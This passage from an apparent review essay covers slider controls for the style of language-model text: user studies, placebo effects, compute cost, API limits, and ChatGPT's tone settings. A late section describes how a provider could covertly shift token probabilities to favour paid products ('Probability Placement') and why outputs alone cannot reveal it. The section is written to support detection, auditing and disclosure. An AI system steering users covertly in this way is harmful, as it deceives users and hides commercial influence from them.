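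Highlights from the attribution ratio show a real difference in probability, so they are not placebic. But users can't check that difference by looking at the page, and random green highlights might seem nearly as convincing. Developers might also be tempted to replace the highlights with a paragraph written by a language model. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026) compared the two formats for explaining why software had identified a review as fake. People rated the written explanations higher on all six measures, including trust and ease of understanding. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) found that adding model-written text to charts about an AI's decisions raised people's ratings of their own understanding by 0.35 points and of their trust by 0.26. Both studies measured people's impressions, so a fluent but wrong account of what a slider did could still be rated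 highly.

Controls can be placebos too. *The Illusion of Control* (Vaccaro and colleagues, 2018) found that people were more satisfied with a social media feed when it had control settings, whether or not the settings worked. A placebo slider raised satisfaction by about one point on a seven-point scale. *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong* (Hsu, Koshy and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test with 762 people and found a much smaller effect. The largest difference between any two groups was equivalent to 0.13 points. Only 28% of people given the placebo slider used it, and using it raised the estimated chance of feeling in control from 8% to 12%.

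On this evidence, a placebo effect probably explains only a small part of how people rate a slider that visibly changes the text. It could matter more for highlights, which are harder to check. Eiband and colleagues recommend comparing real explanations with placebo ones as well as with none. For Malleable Prompting, that would mean showing one group the real highlights and another the same number of highlights on randomly chosen words. Zhang and colleagues compared their system only with a chat window that had no highlights, so their ratings don't show how much people valued the information and how much they just liked seeing some words in green.

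## What people achieved with these controls, and what they felt

User studies have to measure separately whether a slider gets people closer to the text they want and whether it makes them feel more in control, because it may do one without the other. For example, people may feel in control of a slider that hardly changes the text.

### Matching a target text

Zhang and colleagues tested Malleable Prompting with 12 people aged 24 to 37, recruited through social networks and word of mouth. Each person had 15 minutes with Malleable Prompting and 15 minutes with an ordinary chat window. Both interfaces used Qwen3-8B to write the text.

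Participants had to reproduce a finished text as closely as they could, without editing the output by hand. A fixed target gives everyone the same goal, whereas people with a vague goal may accept the first draft. One task used three versions of an email about a schedule change: an informal note to a colleague, a formal and persuasive message to a manager, and a formal apology to a client. The other used three explanations of language models, for technically minded readers, the general public and middle-school pupils. Each participant did one task with each interface, and the researchers varied the order and which task went with which interface.

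Every target had four preferences, such as recipient, formality, tone and format. A rater who did not know which interface had produced a text gave it one point for each preference it clearly met, and a second rater reviewed the scores. The average score was 3.61 out of 4 with Malleable Prompting and 3.31 with chat (p = .036).

An advantage of one preference in twelve over chat is respectable, because chat users were already meeting most of the preferences and there was little room for improvement. The researchers had also written the targets with help from the chat interface, which if anything favoured chat.

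However, sliders are for setting a degree, and the score hardly tests that. Raters recorded whether an email was formal, so one that was much more formal than the target could still earn the point. People also usually set two of the four preferences in each target, the audience and the format, with menus, toggles or steppers, so sliders could affect only about half of the score.

### Which parts of the interface people liked

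Participants rated each interface from 1 to 7 after using it. The table orders the questions by the size of the difference.

| Topic of the question | Malleable Prompting | Chat | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing drafts | 6.58 | 3.08 | 3.50 |
| Transparency | 6.17 | 3.08 | 3.09 |
| Understanding how changes to the prompt affected the text | 6.25 | 3.25 | 3.00 |
| Discovering new preferences | 6.00 | 3.08 | 2.92 |
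| Getting closer to the desired text | 6.42 | 3.58 | 2.84 |
| Thinking through the output | 6.42 | 3.67 | 2.75 |
| Feeling in control | 6.25 | 4.08 | 2.17 |
| Adjusting and steering the output | 5.92 | 4.00 | 1.92 |
| Conveying preferences | 6.00 | 4.75 | 1.25 |

The largest difference is for comparing drafts. Malleable Prompting has a feature for this, a diagram of all the drafts and their settings that lets the user return to any of them. It also has the button for getting suggested preferences from GPT-5.3, which should help people discover new ones. The chat window has neither. The two smallest differences are for steering the output and conveying preferences, where sliders should help most directly. The difference for conveying preferences could easily be due to chance (p = .141).

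This pattern suggests that participants' enthusiasm was largely for features that would work just as well without decoding-time steering. The benefits of those features and of steering can't be fully separated, since better steering would also help people get closer to the text they want. The researchers also based six of their 11 questions on the goals they had designed the system to meet, so a plain chat window was bound to do badly on some of them.

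The suggestion button may have affected the texts as well as the ratings, because participants used it on nearly all their first prompts. In the chat condition, they had to think of everything themselves.

In a fairer comparison, both groups would have the suggestions, the draft history and the highlights. A third group would use the same sliders, but these would send the model instructions such as "formality: 2/7". Without that group, it is unclear how much the decoding method contributed to the score or to the feeling of control.

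### What people did with the widgets

After the matching tasks, participants spent 15 minutes using Malleable Prompting for their own writing, including research articles, a poem and a reflection on a musical. The table covers both parts of the study.

| Widget | Created | Adjustments | Adjustments per widget | Most common use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slider | 277 | 659 | 2.4 | Tone (52%) |
| Toggle | 130 | 63 | 0.5 | Content to include or leave out (64%) |
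| Menu | 92 | 31 | 0.3 | Audience (47%) |
| Stepper | 31 | 16 | 0.5 | Length (55%) |

Sliders accounted for 86% of all adjustments. Participants never changed at least half of the toggles and at least 61 of the 92 menus after creating them, so those widgets did little more than typing the phrase would have.

The frequent slider adjustments are harder to interpret. People may have been fine-tuning a text they nearly liked, or finding out what the slider did, as the participant who tested the maximum first was. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a strategy that users naturally adopt, but they quote only one person who did it. If the habit is common, people made some of the 659 adjustments to learn the scale, and they would have to learn it again for each new attribute.

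In interviews, 11 of the 12 said they preferred Malleable Prompting for writing where style matters, but eight preferred typing for simple, well-defined tasks. Five typed a new request into the prompt when no widget covered what they wanted.

Opinions of the highlights varied. One participant used them to work out that a request to emphasise a paper's contributions conflicted with a request to stay factually accurate. Three wanted something coarser than word-level highlights, and one of them said of tone, "I wouldn't judge through a single word." Two participants wanted the reverse of a highlight, where they could select a passage and see which widget could change it.

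### Less effort with ready-made sliders

DimSteer derives its sliders from differences among the model's own drafts. Mallavarapu and Gu compared it with a chat interface that used the same model, Qwen3.5-4B. Their 16 participants were mostly aged 18 to 24, and 13 of them used AI for writing every day. Each person revised five drafts, every one with both interfaces: two descriptions, two workplace messages and one draft specific to that person.

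Both interfaces could show changes between drafts, so this feature gave DimSteer no advantage. When participants used DimSteer, the researchers told them to rely on the sliders instead of typing instructions.

| Measure | Typing | Sliders |
|---|---|---|
| Effort (median, 1 to 7) | 6 | 2 |
| Mental demand (median, 1 to 7) | 5 | 2 |
| Frustration (median, 1 to 7) | 5 | 2 |
| Time per task (average) | 5.7 minutes | 3.2 minutes |
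| Revisions per task (median) | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| Perceived success (median, 1 to 7) | 6 | 6 |

Every participant was faster with the sliders. They also made more revisions, so the sliders saved time by making each revision quicker.

The saving may come partly from the limited choice. Participants worked until they were satisfied, and each task offered at most three ready-made sliders, though they could add their own. Someone who has tried three sliders may run out of ideas and stop sooner than someone typing, who can always think of another change. Nobody else rated the finished texts, so although participants felt equally successful, we can't conclude that the texts were equally good.

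At the end, 14 of the 16 participants said the sliders took less effort, and 11 preferred them overall. But only nine felt more in control with the sliders, and seven when typing. Eight would choose the sliders for their own writing and eight would choose typing. One who preferred typing wrote, "I have the freedom to explain what exactly I want." Several wanted to use both together.

Participants also seem to have noticed side effects. Their median rating for the statement that the sliders changed only what their labels described was 4.5, where 4 is neutral and 7 is full agreement. Thirteen checked the changes between drafts while using the sliders.

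All 16 participants said the sliders offered changes they wanted, but 15 disagreed that they would have thought to ask for the same changes in a prompt. Before seeing the sliders, participants stated what they wanted to change, and some came close to what the sliders offered. One asked for "more seriousness" and then recognised the "Formality" slider as what they had meant. Another wanted a storm to feel more uncomfortable, and said of the "Dissonance" slider, "I couldn't think of how to describe it". In both cases, the word on the label was part of what helped, so a chat window that suggested the same words might have helped in the same way.

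### A slider, a calibration and a chatbot that learns

Bo and colleagues compared three ways of setting a preference in a chatbot that used activation steering. Fourteen people used it to choose a present, plan a trip to Paris, find restaurants and pick recipes. The preferences, such as budget or luxury, concerned content more than tone, so the study is only indirect evidence about style. But participants rated their own preferences beforehand, so the researchers could compare the results with those ratings.

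The three interfaces, which all let users type as well, were:

- SELECT, a slider from −100 to 100 that users could move at any time.
- CALIBRATE, the procedure described earlier in which users choose between pairs of example answers before the conversation starts.
- LEARN, which estimates from each message how dissatisfied the user is and in which direction the answers should move, then changes the strength automatically. It displays the result, for example as "35% budget".

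Participants used each of these for one task, after doing another task with plain chat. The table compares the results with the preferences they had stated.

| Interface | Average distance from stated preference | Setting on the correct side | Correlation between answers and stated preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SELECT | 27.8 points | 86% | 0.46 |
| CALIBRATE | 41.4 points | 86% | 0.59 |
| LEARN | 50.1 points | 57% | 0.14 |
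| Plain chat | – | – | 0.03 |

The SELECT result is surprising because users set the slider themselves. Their first slider position differed from the rating they had given before the tasks by almost 28 points on average, and in 14% of cases the two were not on the same side of the scale. Part of the difference may come from how people read the slider, but many participants also changed their minds during the tasks. Even a perfectly calibrated slider would miss a user's preference when that preference changes this much.

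Plain chat produced answers with almost no relation to people's preferences, but this result probably understates how well typing can work. The slider and the calibration both showed users a choice such as "budget or luxury?", while in chat they had to think of it themselves. Chat also always came first, when participants were still getting used to the tasks. A chatbot that asked how much the user wanted to spend might have closed much of the gap.

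CALIBRATE's answers matched people's preferences best, yet the steering strengths it chose had almost no correlation (0.04) with the preferences that the answers expressed. The users' typed messages, rather than the steering, may have produced the match. All of these correlations were calculated as if each message were independent, but messages in one conversation share a user and usually a similar setting, so the correlations are less certain than the number of messages suggests.

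The slider was accurate, but people rated it about the same as plain chat, including for control. They rated CALIBRATE higher than chat for satisfaction and for how well they expected it to remember their preferences. Yet among the steered chatbots, Bo and colleagues counted six people who were most likely to use the slider again, five who were most likely to use LEARN and only three who were most likely to use CALIBRATE.

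They also compared each person's favourite of the three steered chatbots with plain chat, and the favourite won on every question. This comparison is biased towards steering, because the best of the three would have beaten plain chat about three times in four even if people had rated all four chatbots at random.

### Sliders that only write prompts

*Textoshop* (2024) is the closest substitute for the comparison group that the Malleable Prompting study lacked. It is a text editor modelled on drawing software, with sliders that set the tone by sending prompts to GPT-4o. Three sliders with 11 positions each give 1,331 possible tones, and users can replace the labels with their own, such as "Shakespearean".

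Twelve people did four editing tasks with this editor and four similar ones with an ordinary editor and a chat window, plus any other software they liked. GPT-4o powered both the editor and the chat window. With this editor, people averaged 2 minutes 23 seconds per task, compared with 3 minutes 19 seconds for the other setup. They rated their success at 4.6 out of 5, compared with 3.9. On a standard usability questionnaire scored out of 100, the editor got 90 and the other setup 69.

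Changing the tone of a dialogue was 41 seconds faster with the sliders than with the ordinary editor and chat. But four of the 12 participants preferred the editor and chat for exploring variations of a text, more than for any other kind of task. One explained that chat showed the variations separately, while the sliders changed the text itself. Some participants also had trouble seeing what a change had done.

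People often mentioned control as an advantage of the new editor. One liked having a slider for tone, complaining that ChatGPT "makes it way too casual" when asked for a casual text. Participants in the Malleable Prompting study had the same complaint about typing prompts. The new editor's slider seemed to help with this problem, even though it only wrote prompts.

The study did not measure how closely the tone followed the slider. In the slope test described earlier, numeric instructions moved the text only about half as much as decoding-time steering did. People can evidently save time and feel more in control even with the weaker method, so the benefits that Zhang and colleagues found may come as much from having sliders as from changing the token probabilities.

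Ease of use improved most for shortening or expanding text precisely, by 2.33 points on a five-point scale. The tool for this prompts the model for eight versions of slightly different lengths, then picks the combination of sentences closest to the target length. Users can see at once whether the text fits the space.

### Why the studies disagree about control

In the Malleable Prompting study, all 12 people felt more in control than with chat. (The reported test statistic is the highest possible for 12 people, which can only happen if everyone's rating went the same way.) The other two studies that asked directly about control found little or no difference.

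| Study | Who chose the attributes | Could people also type requests? | Felt control compared with chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | The user, often with suggestions | Yes | Higher for all 12 |
| Mallavarapu and Gu | Mostly the software | Told to rely on sliders | Higher for 9, lower for 7 |
| Bo and colleagues (SELECT) | The researchers | Yes | About the same on average |

Chance is unlikely to explain the difference between the first two studies, in which 12 of 12 and 9 of 16 people favoured the sliders. If people in both studies were equally likely to favour them, a gap this large would occur only about once in a hundred times. But the questions differed, since one study asked for ratings and the other made people pick an interface. The 9 of 16 result is also imprecise, and is compatible with about 30% to 80% of similar users feeling more in control with sliders.

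Mallavarapu and Gu think discouraging typing probably lowered felt control in their study. That is plausible and fits the requests to combine both methods. But it doesn't explain why the SELECT slider did no better than chat, because the slider's users could type as much as they wanted.

An explanation based on who chose the attributes fits all three results better. With Malleable Prompting, people could turn any phrase into a slider, so they decided what to control as well as how strongly. In the other two studies, someone or something else had mostly chosen what they could control. A DimSteer participant who preferred typing explained, "It is up to me what I want to change." Researchers could test this explanation by giving two groups identical sliders and letting only one group choose them.

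The extra feature of being able to return to any earlier draft could also make people feel in control, whatever the sliders do, because it makes experimenting safe. The matching task may also have helped, because people feel in control more easily when the goal is fixed and visible than when it shifts as they work.

All four studies had small samples, and in three of them most participants used AI daily or weekly. Participants in the *Textoshop* study used it less for writing, with a median of 2.5 on a scale from 1 (never) to 5 (very frequently). In the three studies that report session length, sessions lasted no more than about an hour and a half. Beginners might benefit more, since they have less practice phrasing requests, and so might people writing in a second language. One non-native English speaker in the Malleable Prompting study described not knowing what kind of result to ask for,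 and three others said something similar. But some of the enthusiasm may have been because the tools were new. *Textoshop* suggests following writers for several months to see whether they would keep using such features.

### Controls that do nothing

People can also feel in control when the control they are using has no effect. In the social media feed experiments mentioned earlier, a fake "popularity" slider raised satisfaction, though far less in the larger replication than in the original study.

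Hsu and colleagues designed the repeat to find out why a fake slider would work. People might expect the slider to improve the feed and therefore think it did. They might enjoy clicking, or like having a control even if they never used it. Or the random order that the fake slider produced might be more interesting than the usual one. To separate these explanations, the researchers gave one group a button that only swapped the first two threads, and another group a randomly ordered feed with no controls.

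Only people who used a slider were slightly more satisfied, which supports the first explanation. The button, the random order and an unused slider made no noticeable difference to satisfaction. The working slider did no better than the fake one. Using the fake slider multiplied the estimated chance of feeling in control by 1.5, and using the working one multiplied it by 1.3, both with a wide margin of error. In this experiment, feeling in control did not indicate whether the slider worked.

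A fake text slider could be more convincing than a fake feed slider. When a user moves a style slider, the model writes a new draft, which would usually differ even if the slider were disconnected, because the model samples words at random. Some of these drafts would be better by luck, and the user might credit the slider. Hsu and colleagues suspect that something similar inflated the original result, since the feed showed ten posts at a time and even the fake slider gave people access to more posts. A good test of a style slider would therefore include a group whose slider only produces another draft at the same setting.

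Fake help can also affect ratings of effort. According to *The Illusion of Performance* (2024), a study by Kosch and colleagues found that a supposedly supportive interface that did nothing reduced the workload people reported and made them think they had performed better. Some of the drop in reported effort with DimSteer could have the same cause. The two and a half minutes saved per task are harder to explain that way, because the times come from logs.

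There is also evidence against a large placebo effect. Across 17 experiments with 10,825 people, Klusowski, Small and Simmons (*Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?*, 2021) found that having a choice rarely makes people feel more likely to get the outcome they prefer unless it actually makes that outcome more likely. The mere presence of sliders is therefore unlikely to explain the whole two-point gap in felt control between Malleable Prompting and chat.

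*The Illusion of Control* also reports that in the original feed experiments, people often blamed themselves when a control did not do what they expected, whether the control was real or random. This may be the more important finding for style sliders. Someone who raises "friendly" and sees almost no change might likewise assume that they chose the wrong setting or worded the prompt badly. They could then rate the slider highly for control even though it barely works.

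## What the method costs, and what commercial tone settings offer

Someone who wants to control a model's style can run an open model with Malleable Prompting's formula or use the settings in a commercial assistant. The formula gives finer control, but it takes extra computation and full access to the token scores.

### Five passes for three sliders

For every new token, Malleable Prompting runs the model once on the prompt with the menu and stepper choices filled in, once on the bare task, and once more for each slider's or toggle's phrase. Zhang and colleagues put the total at k + 2 forward passes per token for k sliders and toggles, compared with one for ordinary prompting. Three sliders need five passes per token, so a 400-token email takes 2,000 passes instead of 400.

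The software could skip some of these passes. If the prompt has no menus or steppers, the first two passes are identical, so one is enough. A slider at 0 adds nothing to the scores, so its pass is unnecessary.

Zhang and colleagues shorten the wait in two ways. The first is batching, in which the graphics processor handles all five runs together. When it generates a single text, the processor spends much of its time fetching the model's weights from memory. With a batch, it fetches them once per round for all five runs, so the user should wait much less than five times as long. But the processor still does about five times the arithmetic, and on a busy server the four extra runs take up room that other users' requests could have filled. The provider's cost may therefore rise more than the user's delay.

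The second is to cache the intermediate results for the text so far, so that each run has to process only the newest token. This works because all five runs receive the same new token, which the software draws from the combined scores. Ordinary generation also uses caching, so the fivefold ratio stays the same. Each run needs its own cache, which takes more memory.

Attribution highlights need no further passes for sliders and toggles, but each menu or stepper takes a separate call to GPT-5.3.

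Commercial prices give a rough idea of the added cost. Anthropic charges $40 per million output tokens for Claude Fable 5.2, or 1.6 cents for a 400-token email. If every extra pass cost as much as an output token, three sliders would raise that to 8 cents. The increase would be noticeable for a company serving millions of people, though hardly for one writer.

Other ways of applying three style settings need only one pass per token.

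| Method | Passes per token with three settings | Other work while writing | Preparation for each attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt instruction | 1 | Reading a slightly longer prompt | None |
| Lookup table | 1 | Looking up scores and adding bonuses | Labelled texts |
| Activation vector | 1 | Adding vectors to the activations | Runs on contrasting examples |
| Scaled phrase (Malleable Prompting) | 5 | Combining five sets of scores | None |

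Preparing a table or vector takes work once, while scaling a phrase adds computation to every token. A vector therefore probably takes less computation overall for a formality slider that thousands of people will use. Scaling makes more sense for a phrase that one person types for one email, although preparing a vector can also be quick, since DimSteer takes 19 seconds to make a new one.

### Access to the token scores

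The influence score requires the probability of every token in the vocabulary, with and without the phrase. Anyone who hosts an open-weight model can read these probabilities directly, but a developer using a commercial model gets only what the company's interface returns.

OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference for one of its main interfaces, describes two relevant options. The first returns log-probabilities for up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position. Software could request one token at a time with each version of the prompt and combine the results, but a three-slider email of 400 tokens would take 2,000 requests. The software would also have no scores for words outside the top 20, which is a problem because a strong style setting often promotes words that were unlikely without the phrase.

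The other option, logit bias, lets a developer add a number between −100 and 100 to the logits of chosen tokens. A bias of 1 multiplies a token's odds relative to an unbiased token by about 2.7. The developer sets the bias once per request, whereas the influence score changes at every token, so logit bias could apply a simple word table but not a scaled phrase.

The reference covers GPT-6 models, but with a warning that support varies, particularly for newer reasoning models. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not offer log-probabilities, and it is unclear whether they accept logit bias. The restrictions began before GPT-6. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer quotes the error "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models" but reports still getting some log-probabilities from GPT-5.1.

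Anthropic offers even less. Developers can call Claude through software written for OpenAI's interface, but Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* lists log-probabilities and logit bias as "ignored". Requests that include them still succeed, so a slider connected to logit bias would have no effect, and no error would reveal the problem. From Claude 4.7 onwards, a temperature below 1 causes an error, and the interface caps higher values at 1.

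Claude Fable 5.2 also rejects requests in which the developer supplies the beginning of the model's answer. So even if Anthropic returned every token score, software could not choose a token, add it to the answer, and have the model continue from there.

Google has withdrawn similar settings on some Gemini models. *モデル構成を使用してレスポンスを制御する*, the Japanese version of a Google guide to controlling responses, lists temperature, top-p and top-k as unsupported on the latest general-use Gemini models. In a blog post about Google's migration guide, the developer Schmalbach reports that two newer models, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, accept these settings in requests but ignore them. The change may not cover every model, since a code example in Google's *Content generation parameters* still sets all three for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Google's policy on log-probabilities for its newest models is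 less clear.

Developers' control over decoding depends on where a model is hosted as well as which model they choose. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, has released the weights of models in its Kimi K2 family, so people with enough hardware can run them and read every score. But on its own hosted service, the company does not let developers change the temperature or top-p of Kimi K2.6.

### ChatGPT's tone settings

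On 19 December 2025, OpenAI added four settings to ChatGPT, covering warmth, enthusiasm, headers and lists, and emojis. Each can be set to More, Default or Less. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* say the settings add to the existing overall styles, such as "candid" and "friendly". The reviewer in TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new personality settings let you pick the vibe* would have preferred sliders for warmth and enthusiasm, but more positions would help only if the model responded differently to each one. In Tabach's test, ten adverbs of degree produced only five distinct results.

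OpenAI does not explain how the settings work. *Characteristics in ChatGPT* says only that ChatGPT "will try to follow that style" in the current chat and new ones. OpenAI also offers developers a verbosity setting with the values low, medium and high, and its reference describes how the setting affects length but not how it works.

Some signs suggest that the tone settings add instructions to the prompt. In January 2026, OpenAI changed the default personality of GPT-5.2 Instant in what it called a "Personality System Prompt Update". A system prompt is text that a company places before the user's messages. OpenAI's *Shaping your agent’s personality* recommends written instructions for developers who want personalities similar to ChatGPT's. The descriptions of the settings also read like instructions. For example, "Less" warmth means to "keep the same response length and completeness" in a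 more neutral tone.

This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, since OpenAI could also have trained its models to respond to the settings in a particular way. Nothing in these documents points to decoding-time steering. That method would be expensive for a service of ChatGPT's size, and it barely changed warmth, among other attributes, in the slope test of Malleable Prompting.

The instruction to preserve length and completeness suggests that OpenAI expected side effects, and its own examples show how hard they are to avoid. For the request "Give me tips for preparing for a job interview", the warm and neutral sample answers both have 26 words. The warm one uses some of them for encouragement ("You've got this") and leaves out the neutral one's advice to research the company and confirm the logistics. OpenAI wrote these examples to illustrate the settings, so they do not measure what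 ChatGPT does in practice.

The settings may not help with the emails used as examples so far. In its guide to ChatGPT's personalities, OpenAI says that a personality affects how ChatGPT talks to the user but does not necessarily carry over to emails, code or social media posts that the user asks it to write. For those, ChatGPT follows the request and its context. OpenAI does not say whether the same exception applies to the warmth setting. If it does, a user who selects "More" may not get warmer emails.

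### Do the settings last?

A setting can weaken over time. OpenAI says that a saved memory, such as a preference for serious answers, can override a personality, and that instructions during a chat can obscure it. Model updates can also change the default tone. The January update made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational, and an update on 10 February made its tone "more measured and grounded". If "More" and "Less" are relative to the default, the same setting could have produced noticeably different answers within three weeks.

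There is little independent evidence of how well commercial tone settings work. At launch, Tom's Guide's *OpenAI now lets users customize how enthusiastic ChatGPT is* said it was unclear how much difference the settings would make. There appears to be no systematic test of whether they work reliably or keep working through a long conversation.

Such a test would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could ask the same questions at each setting, with memory turned off, and count the emojis, headers and lists. For warmth, raters could compare answers without knowing which setting produced them, once at the start of a conversation and again after 20 messages. The researchers should also check the answers for accuracy, since a system prompt asking for warmth made some models less accurate in the study by Ibrahim and colleagues.

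### Steering that users cannot see

A provider could also change a model's word choice without telling anyone. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (Camargo, 2026) describes this with the same rule that underlies a style slider, and notes that the token scores can also depend on information about the user. The provider, rather than the user, would choose the attribute and the strength, and could use a higher λ for people who seem easier to persuade. The text could still be accurate. For example, an answer about regulation could dwell on consumer protection or on the cost of compliance without saying anything false.

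Camargo calls the commercial form "Probability Placement". A company pays to make the assistant more likely to name its product first, describe it as "reliable", or mention drawbacks only for competing products. To the user, the result looks like an ordinary recommendation. In earlier proposals for token auctions, by contrast, advertisers openly bid to influence the wording of an advertisement.

The paper's main formal result concerns what outsiders can learn from a model's answers. Suppose a model recommends brand A 40% of the time and brand B 60% of the time, and the provider wants to reverse those figures. With λ = 1, the score for each brand is the logarithm of its target probability divided by its original one:

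- For A, log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41, which multiplies its probability by 1.5 and raises it to 60%.
- For B, log(0.4/0.6) = −0.41, which multiplies its probability by 0.67 and lowers it to 40%.

The same calculation works for any target distribution that includes only tokens the original model could produce. A different model could also recommend A 60% of the time because of its training, without any steering. Someone who sees only the answers cannot tell these two systems apart. Camargo calls this the Inference Attribution Problem, and adds that hidden instructions and retrieved documents can cause similar confusion.

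The proof is sound but modest, as Camargo acknowledges by calling it "deliberately simple". Two systems with identical outputs obviously can't be distinguished by their outputs. In practice, a provider would struggle to calculate the right scores for every context unless it already had a model with the desired behavior. A simpler policy, such as a constant bonus for a brand name, would probably leave clues, because the brand would appear where it doesn't belong.

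Camargo presents no evidence that any major provider steers answers this way, and says the scenarios show "architectural feasibility, not evidence of actual misconduct". The best evidence of feasibility is Google's watermarking system, SynthID-Text, which slightly changes which tokens a model chooses so that software can later recognise the text as machine-written. It has a different purpose, but it shows that a provider can adjust token choices at scale while keeping the text readable.

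The extra computation would not be much of an obstacle either. Camargo rates the overhead of changing token scores as low to moderate. That rating is reasonable for a fixed table but too low for a method that needs five passes. Changing the scores also leaves no hidden instruction for a user to extract. But a company that wanted to favour a product would probably find a hidden instruction easier to write and update, so hidden instructions are also worth looking for.

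When OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026, it said publicly that answers "are generated independently from advertising" and that it labels advertisements and keeps them visually separate. Users cannot confirm the independence from the answers alone, but the statement is specific enough that internal records or a whistleblower could contradict it.

### What detection and disclosure could achieve

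Outsiders can look for suspicious patterns. Camargo suggests asking an assistant many times to compare brand A with brand B, then reversing the order of the names and checking whether it keeps favouring the same brand. Distinguishing a preference as small as 55% from an even split would take roughly 800 answers. Even a clear preference might be deserved, because one product may be better. A sudden change after a commercial deal would be more suspicious, so testers should record the date as well as the model's name.

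Testing is more powerful when the weights are public, because an auditor can run the original model and compare its token probabilities with those of a company's hosted version. In the brand example, half the sum of the absolute differences is 0.2, meaning that a fifth of the probability has moved. The comparison would not show why it moved, since the company might have changed the token scores, added a system prompt or installed a different version of the model.

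Finding the cause requires information from inside the system. Camargo proposes that secure hardware sign a record of the model, the steering policy, the sampling settings and the software in use. The record would contain digital fingerprints, which show whether something has changed without revealing its contents. Authorised auditors could inspect the policy itself. The signature would prove that the declared policy was running, but people would still have to judge whether that policy was fair.

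The law offers partial models for disclosure. US guidance on endorsements calls for disclosing commercial relationships that could affect how people interpret a recommendation, and the EU's Digital Services Act has transparency rules for systems that recommend content. Camargo argues for similar disclosure for assistants, so that users can tell when payment has influenced an answer. The EU's AI Act bans some manipulative techniques, but only under certain conditions, including harm, and a small shift in wording might not meet them.

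Disclosure would be simpler for the tone settings that users choose. If "More" warmth adds an instruction to the prompt, OpenAI could publish that instruction. Users would then know what they had asked for, and researchers could test the same wording on other models.
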